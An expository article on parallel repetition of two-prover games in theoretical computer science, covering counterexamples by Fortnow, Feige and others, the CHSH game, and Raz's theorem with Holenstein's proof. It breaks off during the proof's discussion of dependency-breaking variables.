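# Parallel repetition of two-prover games

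## Two-prover games and the two ways of repeating them

In a two-prover game, a verifier sends one question to each of two provers, who cannot talk to each other, and accepts or rejects their pair of answers by a fixed rule. The provers want the verifier to accept. They know the rule and can agree on a plan beforehand, but each sees only their own question. If even the best plan sometimes fails, the verifier can lower the provers' chance of being accepted by asking more question pairs. It can wait for both answers before sending the next pair, or send all the pairs at once. When the pairs are sent one at a time, the provers' chances multiply, so if their best chance of winning one round is 2/3, their best chance of winning two is 4/9. Sending all the pairs at once is called parallel repetition. The chances need not multiply in that case, and complexity theorists have worked since the late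 1980s to find out how fast they fall as the number of pairs grows.

Interest in these games comes mostly from theoretical computer science. Rao (2008), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, notes that they arise in areas including cryptography, the study of which problems are hard even to approximate, and communication complexity (how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together).

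### Suspects in separate rooms

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true by answering its questions. The verifier has limited time and can toss random coins. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) added a second prover in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. They compared the verifier to an interrogator checking the alibi of two suspects who have prepared their story together and now sit in separate rooms. The suspects cannot foresee the random questions, and neither hears what the other is asked or answers. The second prover was added to improve zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier while revealing nothing else. Until then, such proofs for the large class of problems called NP had relied on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. Using two physically separated provers makes that assumption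 unnecessary.

Their definition requires only that the verifier accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. This allows a lot of error, so repetition mattered from the beginning. Their proof that two provers can do anything k provers can uses it. The verifier sends all its coin tosses to one prover, who writes out the conversations that the k original provers would have had. The verifier then picks one of the k at random and replays that conversation with the other prover, catching a doctored conversation with probability at least 1/k. Repeating this k² times in series reduces the chance of missing a doctored conversation to below e^(−k) and turns a t-round protocol into one with k²t rounds.

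In the same year, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser claimed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that far fewer rounds were enough. They announced that every statement provable by a single prover in many rounds has a one-round, two-prover proof, and that three provers and two rounds suffice for everything several provers can prove. Both arguments ran copies in parallel to lower the error, and assumed that provers who cannot communicate would behave as if the copies were independent. In the later journal version they withdrew the proofs, called the assumption "fallacious", and printed a small counterexample from Fortnow's doctoral thesis. Other researchers eventually built one-round, two-prover proofs with tiny error, but they relied on special features of one particular protocol, so the effect of parallel repetition on an arbitrary game remained an open question.

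### The game and its value

The provers are usually called Alice and Bob. A game G consists of a finite set X of questions for Alice, a finite set Y of questions for Bob, finite sets A and B of possible answers, a probability distribution P over question pairs, and a rule V that assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to every combination of two questions and two answers. The verifier and both provers know G. The verifier draws a pair (x, y) from P, sends x to Alice and y to Bob, receives answers a and b, and accepts if V(x, y, a, b) = 1.

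A strategy is a pair of functions, one that turns Alice's question into her answer and one that turns Bob's question into his. The value of the game is the best that any strategy achieves:

val(G) = max over functions a, b of Pr[V(x, y, a(x), b(y)) = 1], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Alice has |A|^|X| possible functions and Bob has |B|^|Y|, so one could in principle find the maximum by checking every pair. Rao points out that every one-round two-prover proof can be described in terms of such games. Each statement defines a game, and when the statement is false, the value of that game is the soundness error, the highest probability with which cheating provers can get the statement accepted.

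*Parallel Repetition* (Holenstein, 2009) uses a slight variation on Fortnow's counterexample, a game small enough that the search fits in a table. All questions and answers are single bits. The verifier picks the question pair (x, y) uniformly at random from (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and accepts the answers a and b if "x or a" differs from "y or b". If both provers receive 0, exactly one of them must answer 1. Otherwise, the prover who received 0 must answer 0.

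Each prover can use any of the four functions from a bit to a bit, so there are sixteen pairs of strategies. A prover's answer to question 1 doesn't affect the outcome, because "1 or anything" is 1. Only the provers' answers to question 0 matter, which leaves four cases.

| Alice's answer to 0 | Bob's answer to 0 | Questions (0,0) | Questions (0,1) | Questions (1,0) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
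| 0 | 0 | lose | win | win | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | win | win | lose | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | win | lose | win | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | lose | lose | lose | 0 |

The value is 2/3.

The provers cannot raise their chance of winning above val(G) by tossing coins, even if they carry identical copies of a random string r into their separate rooms. For each fixed r they play an ordinary strategy, which wins with probability at most val(G). Their overall chance of winning is the average of these probabilities over r, so some fixed string does at least as well, and the provers could agree on it in advance. Coins that only one prover sees are a special case, since the provers can set aside part of the shared string for Alice alone and part for Bob alone.

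In the bit game, suppose the shared string r picks one of the three good rows of the table at random. The provers then lose with probability 1/3 on every question pair, instead of always losing on one pair and never on the others. Their overall chance of losing is unchanged. The argument requires only that r be independent of the question pair, and the proof about sequential repetition below also uses this independence. The provers of Ben-Or and colleagues share a random tape for a different purpose. Honest provers use it to mask their messages so that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

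### Kinds of game

Much of the later theory gives better results for projection games. Raz, in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, calls a game a projection game if, for every question pair (x, y), there is a function f such that the verifier accepts Alice's answer a and Bob's answer b exactly when a = f(b). Each answer from Bob therefore leaves Alice exactly one acceptable answer.

For example, suppose a logical formula is made up of clauses on three variables each, such as "u or v or not w". The verifier sends Bob a random clause and sends Alice a random variable from that clause. Bob names one of the seven settings of the three variables that make the clause true, Alice names a value for her variable, and the verifier accepts if they agree on that variable. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, both provers can answer from it and always win. Otherwise, Alice's answers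 define an assignment that violates some clause. If the verifier picks that clause, Bob must disagree with Alice on at least one of its three variables, so the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/3. Feige and Kilian (1994), in *Two Prover Protocols*, observe that many known proof systems have this form, with one prover answering a whole set of questions and the other answering a single question from the set as a check.

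A unique game is a projection game in which the function f is one-to-one and onto, so that either answer determines the other. For example, suppose the answers are 0, 1 and 2, each question pair comes with a number c, and the verifier accepts when a − b leaves remainder c on division by 3. Then for each answer Bob gives, the verifier accepts exactly one answer from Alice, and vice versa.

With one-bit answers the same idea gives XOR games, in which acceptance depends only on whether the two answers are equal or different. The best-known example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier sends each prover an independent random bit and accepts if a + b, taken modulo 2, equals 1 when both questions are 1 and equals 0 otherwise. A short parity argument gives its value. Write a₀ and a₁ for Alice's answers to the two questions, and b₀ and b₁ for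 Bob's. To win on all four question pairs, the provers need

a₀ + b₀ = 0, a₀ + b₁ = 0, a₁ + b₀ = 0, a₁ + b₁ = 1 (modulo 2).

The left-hand sides sum to 0, since each answer appears twice, and the right-hand sides sum to 1, so at least one equation fails. Answering 0 to everything satisfies three of the four, so the value is 3/4.

CHSH is also a free game, meaning that the verifier draws the two questions independently, so a prover's question carries no information about the other prover's. Holenstein's bit game is not free, because the pair (1,1) never occurs and a prover who receives 1 therefore knows that the other received 0. Fortnow's original version is free, since the verifier draws two independent fair bits and applies the same acceptance rule. The provers always lose on (1,1), which occurs with probability 1/4, so the value drops from 2/3 to 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2.

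### One pair at a time

Suppose the verifier plays n rounds of a game G with value v. It sends each new question pair only after it has both answers to the previous one, and it accepts if the provers win every round. Write Wᵢ for the event that they win round i. Then

Pr[W₁ and … and Wₙ] = Pr[W₁] · Pr[W₂ given W₁] · … · Pr[Wₙ given W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁],

and it is enough to show that every factor on the right is at most v.

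Let h be the history before round i, meaning all the earlier questions and answers. Alice's answer in round i can depend only on her part of h and her new question xᵢ, so with h fixed it is a function of xᵢ alone. Likewise, Bob's answer is a function of yᵢ alone. Together the two functions form a strategy for a single copy of G. The verifier draws (xᵢ, yᵢ) independently of h, so the pair still has distribution P, and the provers win round i with probability at most v given h. This holds for every history, so averaging over those in which the provers won every earlier round gives Pr[Wᵢ | W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁] ≤ v. Multiplying these n conditional probabilities shows that the provers win all n rounds with probability at most vⁿ.

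The provers can reach vⁿ by using their best single-copy strategy in every round, so the value of the sequential game is exactly vⁿ. For the bit game, twenty rounds reduce the value from 2/3 to about 0.0003.

The history h plays the same role as the random string r did earlier. Both provers may know part of it and base their answers on it, but it is independent of the new question pair, so it cannot help them. The proof covers stronger provers than it needs to, since it would hold even if Alice and Bob met between rounds and shared everything they had seen so far. It requires only that they cannot communicate from the moment the verifier sends a question pair until it has received both answers.

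### One prover, many questions at once

Asking everything at once does no harm by itself. A single prover of unlimited power gains nothing from it.

Consider first a game with one prover. The verifier tosses some coins, sends a question q that depends on them, and accepts or rejects the answer based on the coins, some of which the prover has not seen. Let w(q) be the highest probability of acceptance that any answer to q can achieve. An optimal prover succeeds with probability p, the average of w(q) over the verifier's questions. Now suppose n independent copies are run at once, so the prover sees q₁, …, qₙ together and each answer may depend on all of them. Once the questions are fixed, the coins still hidden in different copies are independent, so the probability that a list of answers passes every copy is the product of the probabilities for the separate copies, which is at most w(q₁)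 · … · w(qₙ). The questions are also independent, so the average of this last product is the product of the averages, and the prover succeeds with probability at most pⁿ.

In *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* (2023), Oded Goldreich writes out the proof for conversations of any length. He represents the conversation as a tree whose branches are the possible next messages. A leaf has value 1 if the verifier accepts there and 0 otherwise. Where the verifier speaks next, a node's value is the average of its children's values. Where the prover speaks next, it is the maximum, since a perfect prover picks the best message. The value at the root is the prover's best chance of success.

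A position in the n-fold conversation is a list of n positions in the single conversation, one for each copy, and its value is the product of their values. This holds at the leaves because the verifier accepts only if every copy accepts. As we work back towards the root, it remains true at each of the verifier's moves because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. It remains true at each of the prover's moves because the maximum of a product of non-negative numbers that the prover can choose separately is the product of their maxima. The value at the root is therefore exactly pⁿ.

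The result extends to a verifier that requires only a majority of m copies to accept. If a false claim passes one copy with probability at most 1/2 − δ, it passes the majority test with probability at most e^(−2δ²m).

Goldreich warns against simply assuming that the best prover treats the copies separately. The assumption is true for one prover with unlimited computing power but false in general for several provers. It can also fail for a single prover with limited computing power. In *Does parallel repetition lower the error in computationally sound protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor give four-round protocols with such a prover whose error parallel repetition does not lower at all.

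### The step that breaks

In the n-fold parallel repetition of G, written Gⁿ, the verifier draws n independent question pairs, sends x₁, …, xₙ to Alice and y₁, …, yₙ to Bob, and accepts only if they win all n copies. The verifier judges each copy, usually called a coordinate, separately by the original rule. However, a prover's answer in one copy may depend on all n questions that prover received.

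For n = 2, the first step of the sequential proof still works in parallel play, giving Pr[W₁] ≤ v. The questions x₂ and y₂ are independent of the first pair, and the provers could have sampled them from a shared random string, so seeing them doesn't help the provers win copy 1. The second step, bounding Pr[W₂ | W₁] by v, fails. In sequential play, the first round is over before the verifier draws the second pair. In parallel play, Alice's first answer may depend on x₂ and Bob's on y₂, so whether they win copy 1 can depend on the second pair. Conditioning on W₁ can therefore change the distribution of the second pair, in a way that depends on the first pair, and the sequential argument no longer gives the bound.

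The bit game makes this concrete. Let Alice answer copy 1 with her question from copy 2, so that a₁ = x₂, and let Bob do the same, b₁ = y₂. There are nine equally likely combinations of first and second pair. The provers win copy 1 in six of them:

| First pair | Second pairs with which they win copy 1 |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1), (1,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,0), (0,1) |
| (1,0) | (0,0), (1,0) |

Each of the three possible second pairs appears twice in the right-hand column, so the second pair is still uniform given a win in copy 1. But it now depends on the first pair. Suppose Alice holds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Before conditioning, Bob's second question is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given a win in copy 1, the first pair must be (1,0) and the second (0,0), so Bob's second question is 0. If Alice instead holds x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, three combinations are left, and Bob's second question is 1 with probability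 2/3. Alice could not learn either of these things from a single copy of the game.

When Alice answers, she does not know whether the provers have won copy 1, but she can safely act as though they have. If they have lost it, they have lost the repeated game, and her answer in copy 2 cannot make that worse. Each prover can therefore answer every copy as if the provers had won all the others, and given those wins, the questions are correlated in ways the verifier did not intend.

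A single prover gets no such advantage, because once all the questions are fixed, winning copy 1 gives no information about the coins still hidden in copy 2. With two provers, Bob's question y₂ is hidden from Alice, but Bob uses it to choose his answer to copy 1.

Holenstein gives a starker example of what a proof of any upper bound must handle. Suppose each question pair contains a bit that both provers see, and some strategy wins one particular copy exactly when the sum of the n shared bits is even. Given that win, each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the sum must be even. Now suppose Alice and Bob try to turn their strategy for Gⁿ into one for a single copy of G by placing the real question pair in some coordinate and making up the rest. If they make up the others without looking at the real pair, the sum will be odd half the time.

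### What rounds cost

Sequential repetition gives exactly vⁿ, and the proof takes half a page. The reasons for using parallel repetition instead are partly practical. Sequential play takes n exchanges, each as slow as the slower prover, and the number of exchanges can grow quickly, as in the k²t rounds of Ben-Or and colleagues. The verifier must also ensure that the provers are apart during every exchange, either by keeping them isolated throughout or by isolating them again each time, whereas parallel questions require this for only one exchange.

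The more important, mathematical reason is that a one-round game can be represented as a graph. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games*, an MIT course text, uses one vertex for each question and one edge for each question pair the verifier might ask. A strategy assigns an answer to every vertex, and each edge carries a constraint on the two answers at its ends. The value of the game is the largest fraction of constraints, weighted by how often the verifier asks them, that any assignment satisfies. Computing the value is then a familiar type of optimisation problem, which researchers use as a starting point for showing that other optimisation problems are hard to approximate. Sequential play cannot be represented this way because Alice's third answer can depend on her first two questions as well as her third, so a strategy does not assign a single answer to each question. The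 verdict after n rounds also depends on 2n answers, whereas each constraint in the graph involves only two.

The parallel repetition Gⁿ is still a one-round game between two provers, but it is larger. Alice has |X|ⁿ possible questions and |A|ⁿ possible answers, and the verifier needs n times as many random bits. If n is constant and the original game has polynomial size (the number of questions grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the statement), then Gⁿ does too.

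Feige and Kilian compare parallel repetition with the algebraic methods of error reduction available in 1994. Those methods could make the error exponentially small, but they lengthened questions and answers by more than a constant factor even for a modest improvement, required much harder computations from the provers, and destroyed the zero-knowledge property. Parallel repetition avoids these problems, but no one had proved that it reduced the error at a reasonable rate. Verbitsky had recently shown that enough parallel copies bring the error of any game of value below 1 arbitrarily close to 0, but his argument gave no constructive bound on how many copies are enough.

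Two bounds on the repeated value need no theory at all:

vⁿ ≤ val(Gⁿ) ≤ v.

The lower bound holds because Alice and Bob can play their best single-copy strategy in each copy separately. The upper bound holds because winning every copy requires winning copy 1, which the provers do with probability at most v no matter how they use the other questions. By the same reasoning, an extra copy never raises the value.

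Some games attain the lower bound vⁿ. If the verifier sends Bob a random bit and accepts when Alice guesses it, then in n copies she must guess n independent bits with no information about them, so the value is exactly 2⁻ⁿ. Other games attain the upper bound v at n = 2, so two parallel copies have the same value as one. For twenty copies of a game with value 2/3, the easy bounds allow any value from 0.0003 to 0.67. Raz's parallel repetition theorem shows that the value of Gⁿ falls exponentially in n whenever v is below 1, though the rate can be considerably slower than vⁿ.

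## Games whose value does not fall as expected

In 1991 Uriel Feige constructed a game whose value stays the same when two copies are played in parallel. The verifier sends Alice a random bit x and Bob an independent random bit y. Each prover answers with a name, "Alice" or "Bob", and a bit. They win if they name the same prover and both give the bit that prover received.

### One gamble in place of two

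The prover who is not named has to guess the other's input. If the provers agree beforehand to always name Alice, she reports her input x correctly and Bob's guess is right half the time, so the value of the game is at least 1/2.

*A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* states that the value of the game is exactly 1/2, and a short count shows that it cannot be higher. There are four equally likely question pairs. Let m be the number of Bob's two possible questions on which he names Alice, and k the number of Alice's two possible questions on which she names Bob. When both name Alice, Bob must state her bit x to win. His answer to each question contains a single bit, which matches only one value of x, so the provers win at most m question pairs by both naming Alice. By the same reasoning, they win at most k pairs by both naming Bob, for a total of at most m + k. If m + k is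 2 or less, they win at most half the pairs. Otherwise, m or k equals 2. If k = 2, Alice never names herself, so the provers can win only by both naming Bob, on at most two pairs. If m = 2, Bob never names himself, so they can win only by both naming Alice, again on at most two pairs.

The verifier now plays two copies at once, sending x₁ and x₂ to Alice and y₁ and y₂ to Bob. Both provers name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2. Alice gives the bit x₁ in both copies, and Bob gives y₂ in both. Alice ignores x₂ and Bob ignores y₁, so each row of this table covers four of the sixteen equally likely cases.

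| x₁ | y₂ | Copy 1: Alice answers | Copy 1: Bob answers | Copy 1 | Copy 2: Alice answers | Copy 2: Bob answers | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Alice, 0 | Alice, 0 | win | Bob, 0 | Bob, 0 | win |
| 0 | 1 | Alice, 0 | Alice, 1 | lose | Bob, 0 | Bob, 1 | lose |
| 1 | 0 | Alice, 1 | Alice, 0 | lose | Bob, 1 | Bob, 0 | lose |
| 1 | 1 | Alice, 1 | Alice, 1 | win | Bob, 1 | Bob, 1 | win |

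In copy 1 Bob has to guess x₁, and he guesses y₂. In copy 2 Alice has to guess y₂, and she guesses x₁. Both guesses are right when x₁ = y₂ and both are wrong otherwise, so the provers win both copies with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they played the copies independently. They can't do better than 1/2, because adding a second copy never raises the value.

The provers have not become any better at a single copy, which they still lose half the time. What they have changed is when they lose. For any strategy on two copies,

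Pr[win both] = Pr[win copy 1] + Pr[win copy 2] − 1 + Pr[lose both].

When a game of value v is played twice in parallel, the provers win each copy with probability at most v. To win both with probability greater than v², they must lose both copies together more often than they would by playing each copy optimally and independently. Over n copies, they lose at least n(1 − v) on average. The verifier rejects a run if even one copy is lost, so the provers do best to concentrate their losses in the same few runs. They do this by letting the answer in one copy depend on a question from another.

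### Fortnow's game

Fortnow's counterexample came two years earlier and shows a smaller gain. It is the free version of the bit game, where the question pair (1,1) can also occur and the provers still need "x or a" to differ from "y or b". One copy has value 1/2. For two copies, Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, has each prover answer 0 in both if its two questions are both 0, and 1 in both otherwise. Each prover's "question or answer" is then the same in both copies, so the verifier makes the same comparison twice. The provers win both copies when exactly one of them has received two zeros, which has probability 2 · 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/8, compared with 1/4 for independent play.

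No strategy wins both copies with probability greater than 3/8. The provers always lose on the question pair (1,1), which appears in neither copy with probability 9/16. When it doesn't appear, they are playing two copies of Holenstein's bit game and win both with probability at most 2/3. Their overall probability of winning is therefore at most 9/16 · 2/3 = 3/8.

The value of the bit game stays at 2/3 when two copies are played in parallel. Holenstein's provers answer copy 1 with their questions from copy 2, as before, and now also answer copy 2 with their questions from copy 1. The verifier then checks in both copies whether "x₁ or x₂" differs from "y₁ or y₂", so the provers win both copies on the same six of the nine question combinations.

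The value of Fortnow's game still shrinks exponentially under repetition. The players always lose on (1,1), so n copies have value at most (3/4)ⁿ. Fortnow reported that he could find neither a game without such a decrease nor a proof that every game has one. He conjectured that the round-saving claims he had made with Rompel and Sipser were true but would need new techniques to prove.

The provers can group an even number n of copies into pairs and use the two-copy strategy in each, so the bit game repeated n times has value at least (2/3)^(n/2). For twenty copies this bound is about 0.017, nearly sixty times the 0.0003 that sequential play allows. The bound still decays exponentially, but it is multiplied by 2/3 for every two copies added instead of for every one. In other games, the players can coordinate over larger groups of copies. Feige found a three-player game that keeps its value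 of 2/3 through three copies (Mittal 2025, *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics*). In the odd cycle game, a puzzle about two-colouring a ring, the provers coordinate across all n copies.

### CHSH: failures that overlap only in part

In the CHSH game, the provers receive bits x and y and win if their answers a and b satisfy a + b = xy modulo 2. The game has value 3/4, so playing two copies independently wins both with probability 9/16. Cleve, Unger and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Quantum XOR Proof Systems*, report that the value of two copies is 10/16. Scott Aaronson showed them a strategy that achieves 10/16, and then found that the result was already in a physics paper, *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole*.

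In one strategy that reaches 10/16, Alice answers the product x₁x₂ in copy 1 and 0 in copy 2, and Bob answers 0 in copy 1 and the product y₁y₂ in copy 2.

- In copy 1 the provers need x₁x₂ = x₁y₁, which holds if x₁ = 0 or x₂ = y₁.
- In copy 2 they need y₁y₂ = x₂y₂, which holds if y₂ = 0 or x₂ = y₁.

Half the time x₂ = y₁, and the players win both copies. In the other half they win both only if x₁ and y₂ are both 0, which happens in a quarter of those cases. They therefore win both copies with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

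The next table sets independent play beside coordinated play for Feige's game and for CHSH, in sixteenths.

| Game and strategy | Win both | Win only copy 1 | Win only copy 2 | Lose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feige's game, copies played independently | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feige's game, coordinated | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| CHSH, copies played independently | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CHSH, coordinated | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

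In both CHSH rows, the provers win each copy with probability 12/16. When they coordinate their answers across the two copies, the probability in each middle column, where they win only one copy, falls by 1/16. The probabilities of winning both copies and of losing both each rise by 1/16.

Why can't they do better than 10/16? Cleve and colleagues use an expansion that gives the answer. Let z₁ be +1 if the provers win copy 1 and −1 if they lose it, and define z₂ in the same way for copy 2. The product (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)/4 is 1 if they win both and 0 otherwise. Taking averages,

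Pr[win both] = (1 + E[z₁] + E[z₂] + E[z₁z₂]) / 4.

The averages of z₁ and z₂ are at most 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The last term depends on how often the provers win both copies or lose both, which happens when (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂) equals x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ modulo 2. This condition defines a new game in which each prover in effect gives one bit, the sum of its two answers modulo 2.

A four-by-four table gives a bound on the value of that game. It has a row for each pair of questions Alice can receive and a column for each pair Bob can receive, and its entry is +1 if x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ is even and −1 if it is odd. Any two columns agree in two rows and differ in the other two, so the columns are perpendicular vectors of length 2. Bob's strategy gives each column a sign, and the signed sum of the four columns has length 4. Alice's strategy gives each row a sign, and her signs form a vector of length 2. The inner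 product of these two vectors is at most 8, so among the 16 cases, those where the players win both copies or lose both outnumber the rest by at most 8. If zᵢ is +1 when the players win copy i and −1 when they lose it, then E[z₁z₂] is at most 1/2. Since E[z₁] and E[z₂] are also at most 1/2, the probability of winning both copies is at most (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 5/8.

If the provers play the two copies independently, E[z₁z₂] is only 1/4, and coordinating across copies helps only by raising this term. Provers who share entangled quantum particles win a single copy of CHSH more often, but they gain nothing by coordinating across copies.

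### Long answers and many copies

In the examples so far, the value falls more slowly than expected but still exponentially. Feige and Verbitsky (1996), in *Error reduction by parallel repetition*, proved that no single rate holds for every game of a given value. As Holenstein states their result, for infinitely many numbers s there is a game in which the provers have s possible pairs of answers, the value of one copy is at most 3/4, and the value of n copies is still above 1/8, where n grows in proportion to log s / log log s.

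No constant c < 1 satisfies val(Gⁿ) ≤ cⁿ for every n and every game G of value at most 3/4. If c = 0.99 worked, for example, 207 copies would bring the value of every such game below 1/8, but Feige and Verbitsky construct one whose value stays above 1/8 for more than 207 copies. Their construction gives such a game for any number of copies, so it rules out every c < 1.

A bound can survive if its exponent is n/f(s) instead of n, for some function f that grows with the number of possible answers. The same games then force f(s) to grow at least as fast as log s / log log s. The exponent in Raz's theorem divides n by log s, which is the answer length. For answers of length 1,000 bits, log log s is about 10, so apart from constant factors his bound is at most about ten times more pessimistic than it needs to be. Feige and Verbitsky describe Raz's bounds as "nearly best possible". (Their abstract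 has the number of copies needed as inversely proportional to the answer length. It is the rate of decay that is inversely proportional, and the number of copies grows with the length.)

Long answers help the provers because they leave room to write down, in every copy, all the questions a prover has received. One way to build a game that exploits this uses random choices. Let each prover have N possible questions, which the verifier draws independently, and call any sequence of n questions a list. For every combination of a list for Alice and a list for Bob, toss a fair coin, and let W be the set of combinations that came up heads. Both provers know W. To answer a question, a prover gives a position between 1 and n together with a list. The verifier accepts if

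1. both provers give the same position,
2. each prover's list has its actual question at that position, and
3. the pair of lists is in W.

In n parallel copies, each prover answers copy k with position k and the list of n questions it received. Every copy then passes the first two checks, and the third check is the same in all n copies. The provers win all n copies if their two lists form a pair in W, which happens with probability about 1/2, and lose all n otherwise.

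In a single copy of the game, each prover receives only one real question and must make up the rest of its list. Suppose both provers always give position k. Their plan then assigns one list to each question, producing N² different pairs of lists, and an independent coin flip decides whether each pair is in W. The plan wins more than 3/4 of the time only if more than 3/4 of these pairs are in W, which happens with probability at most e^(−N²/8). There are roughly N^(2Nn) such plans. If N is a large enough multiple of n log n, then N^(2Nn) · e^(−N²/8) is far below 1, so for some choice of W no such plan wins more than 3/4 of the time.

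The provers cannot raise their chance of winning above 3/4 by varying the position they give. If Alice gives each position on at most three quarters of her questions, her position matches Bob's at most three quarters of the time. If she gives one position more often than that, a similar count over the questions on which both provers give it shows that they still win at most three quarters of the time.

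Writing down a list takes n log N bits, so a pair of answers takes roughly 2n log n bits. This means n can grow like log s / log log s, the same order as in Feige and Verbitsky's theorem. The players win or lose all n copies together, just as they do with the two copies of Feige's game.

The number of questions N grows with n in this construction, and some such growth is unavoidable. Verbitsky had proved that, for a fixed set of question pairs, enough copies bring any game of value below 1 arbitrarily close to value 0, however long the answers are. A general bound can therefore omit the answer length if it depends on the size of the question set instead, but Verbitsky's bound falls extraordinarily slowly. Mittal attributes this slow decay to a theorem in combinatorics about how dense a set can be while avoiding certain patterns. Mittal also shows that when answers can be arbitrarily long,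 no bound that holds for all games with the same questions can improve on what such pattern-avoiding sets allow.

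## Raz's theorem and how it is proved

Unlike Verbitsky's bound, a bound that takes the answer length into account can fall exponentially. Feige and Lovász had conjectured that the value of Gⁿ falls exponentially for every game of value below 1, and Raz proved it in *A parallel repetition theorem* (1998). Suppose val(G) is at most 1 − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1/2. Then

val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε^c)^(Ω(n/ℓ)).

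Here the provers lose a single copy with probability at least ε. The answer length ℓ = log₂(|A|·|B|) + 1 is one more than the number of bits needed to write down a pair of answers. The notation Ω(n/ℓ) means at least a fixed positive multiple of n/ℓ. This multiple and the constant c are the same for every game.

Raz's original proof gives c = 32, although he did not spell out how the base depends on the value of the game. Holenstein's shorter proof gives c = 3. For ε = 0.1 the difference is between 10⁻³² and 10⁻³. Leaving aside the answer length and the hidden multiples, the number of copies needed to halve the bound drops from the order of 10³² to the order of 1,000. Holenstein also gives a version with nothing hidden. If G has value v, then

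val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(n/ℓ), with ℓ = log₂(|A|·|B|).

Feige and Verbitsky's games show that some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable.

### One more coordinate

For any strategy for Gⁿ, let W_j be the event that the provers win copy j. As in sequential play, their chance of winning all n copies is a product of conditional probabilities, and we can take the copies in any order. But Pr[W₂ | W₁] can be larger than v, and in Feige's game it can be 1.

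A win in one copy can guarantee a win in a second, but it cannot do the same for every other copy once there are enough of them. This is the core of the proof. Suppose the provers win all the copies in some set S of m coordinates with probability p, and write W_S for that event. Holenstein shows that some coordinate j outside S satisfies

Pr[W_j | W_S] ≤ v + 15·√((mℓ + log₂(1/p)) / (n − m)).

The second term is an error that shrinks as n grows. It is small as long as m is small compared with n/ℓ and p is not yet tiny. If p is tiny, the provers hardly ever win the copies in S, so they win all n copies at most that rarely, and the desired bound already holds.

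Feige's game shows what the inequality allows and what it rules out. An answer is a name and a bit, so a pair of answers takes four bits. The provers win copy 1 half the time, which adds one more bit and makes the numerator under the root 4 + 1 = 5. With two copies the error term is 15·√5, about 34, so the inequality rules nothing out. It becomes useful only when the error term is below 1/2, which requires n to exceed 4,501. With that many copies, provers who play the copies in pairs still win copy 2 whenever they win copy 1, but they win copy 3 only half the time.

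The proof of the inequality turns the provers' strategy for n copies into a strategy for a single copy. The provers agree on a coordinate j in advance. When Alice receives a real question x and Bob a real question y, they put these in position j and invent the questions for the other n − 1 copies. Each then applies the strategy for Gⁿ to the full list of n questions and returns its answer in position j. If the invented lists had exactly the same joint distribution as lists from runs in which the provers won every copy in S, they would win the single copy with probability Pr[W_j | W_S]. This probability could not exceed v, because no strategy wins a single copy with probability greater than v, even with shared random bits. The provers can only produce lists with approximately this distribution, and the error term measures how far off they are.

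### What a win reveals about one coordinate

Statistical distance measures how near two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give any single event. So if the distribution of the provers' lists is at distance δ from the right one, their chance of winning is off by at most δ.

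For the simulation to work, the question pair in position j of a winning run must look like a fresh pair from the verifier. Conditioning on a win can distort the questions, so the proof needs a limit on the distortion. It comes from another way of comparing distributions, the relative entropy

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(u)·log₂(P(u)/Q(u)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes u. Let U₁, …, U_k be independent random variables, and condition on some event of probability p.

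1. Conditioning multiplies the probability of any particular list of outcomes by at most 1/p. Every logarithm in the sum is then at most log₂(1/p), and so is the relative entropy between the conditioned list and the original one.
2. Because the original variables are independent, the relative entropies of the k separate variables add up to no more than the relative entropy of the whole list.
3. The square of the statistical distance is never larger than the relative entropy.

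If δ_j is the distance by which conditioning moves variable j, then

δ₁² + … + δ_k² ≤ log₂(1/p).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on k, so the bound on the total squared distance is the same however many variables there are. For a million fair coin tosses and an event of probability about 1/1000, the right-hand side is about 10, so the average squared distance is at most about 0.00001 and the average distance at most about 0.003. Conditioning on the event can still change the distributions of a few variables a lot. If the event is that the first ten tosses are all heads, the distance is 1/2 for each of those ten, which contributes 2.5 to the total squared distance, and the other 999,990 tosses aren't affected.

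If the variables are the question pairs and the event is W_S, most question pairs outside S keep nearly the distribution the verifier gave them. This is necessary for the simulation but not sufficient. In two copies of Holenstein's bit game, the second question pair was exactly uniform given a win in the first copy, yet the provers exploited the link between the two pairs.

### Revealing one question from each pair

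Alice has to generate questions that are consistent with the ones Bob generates, without communicating with him. The verifier draws x_i and y_i jointly, so they may be correlated within a copy. Conditioning on winning the copies in S also correlates questions from different copies.

Both kinds of link disappear if the provers share the right partial information. For each coordinate i outside S other than j, a shared coin flip decides whether both provers learn x_i or both learn y_i. Let R consist of these revealed questions, together with both questions and both answers in every copy in S. The variables in R are often called dependency-breaking variables.

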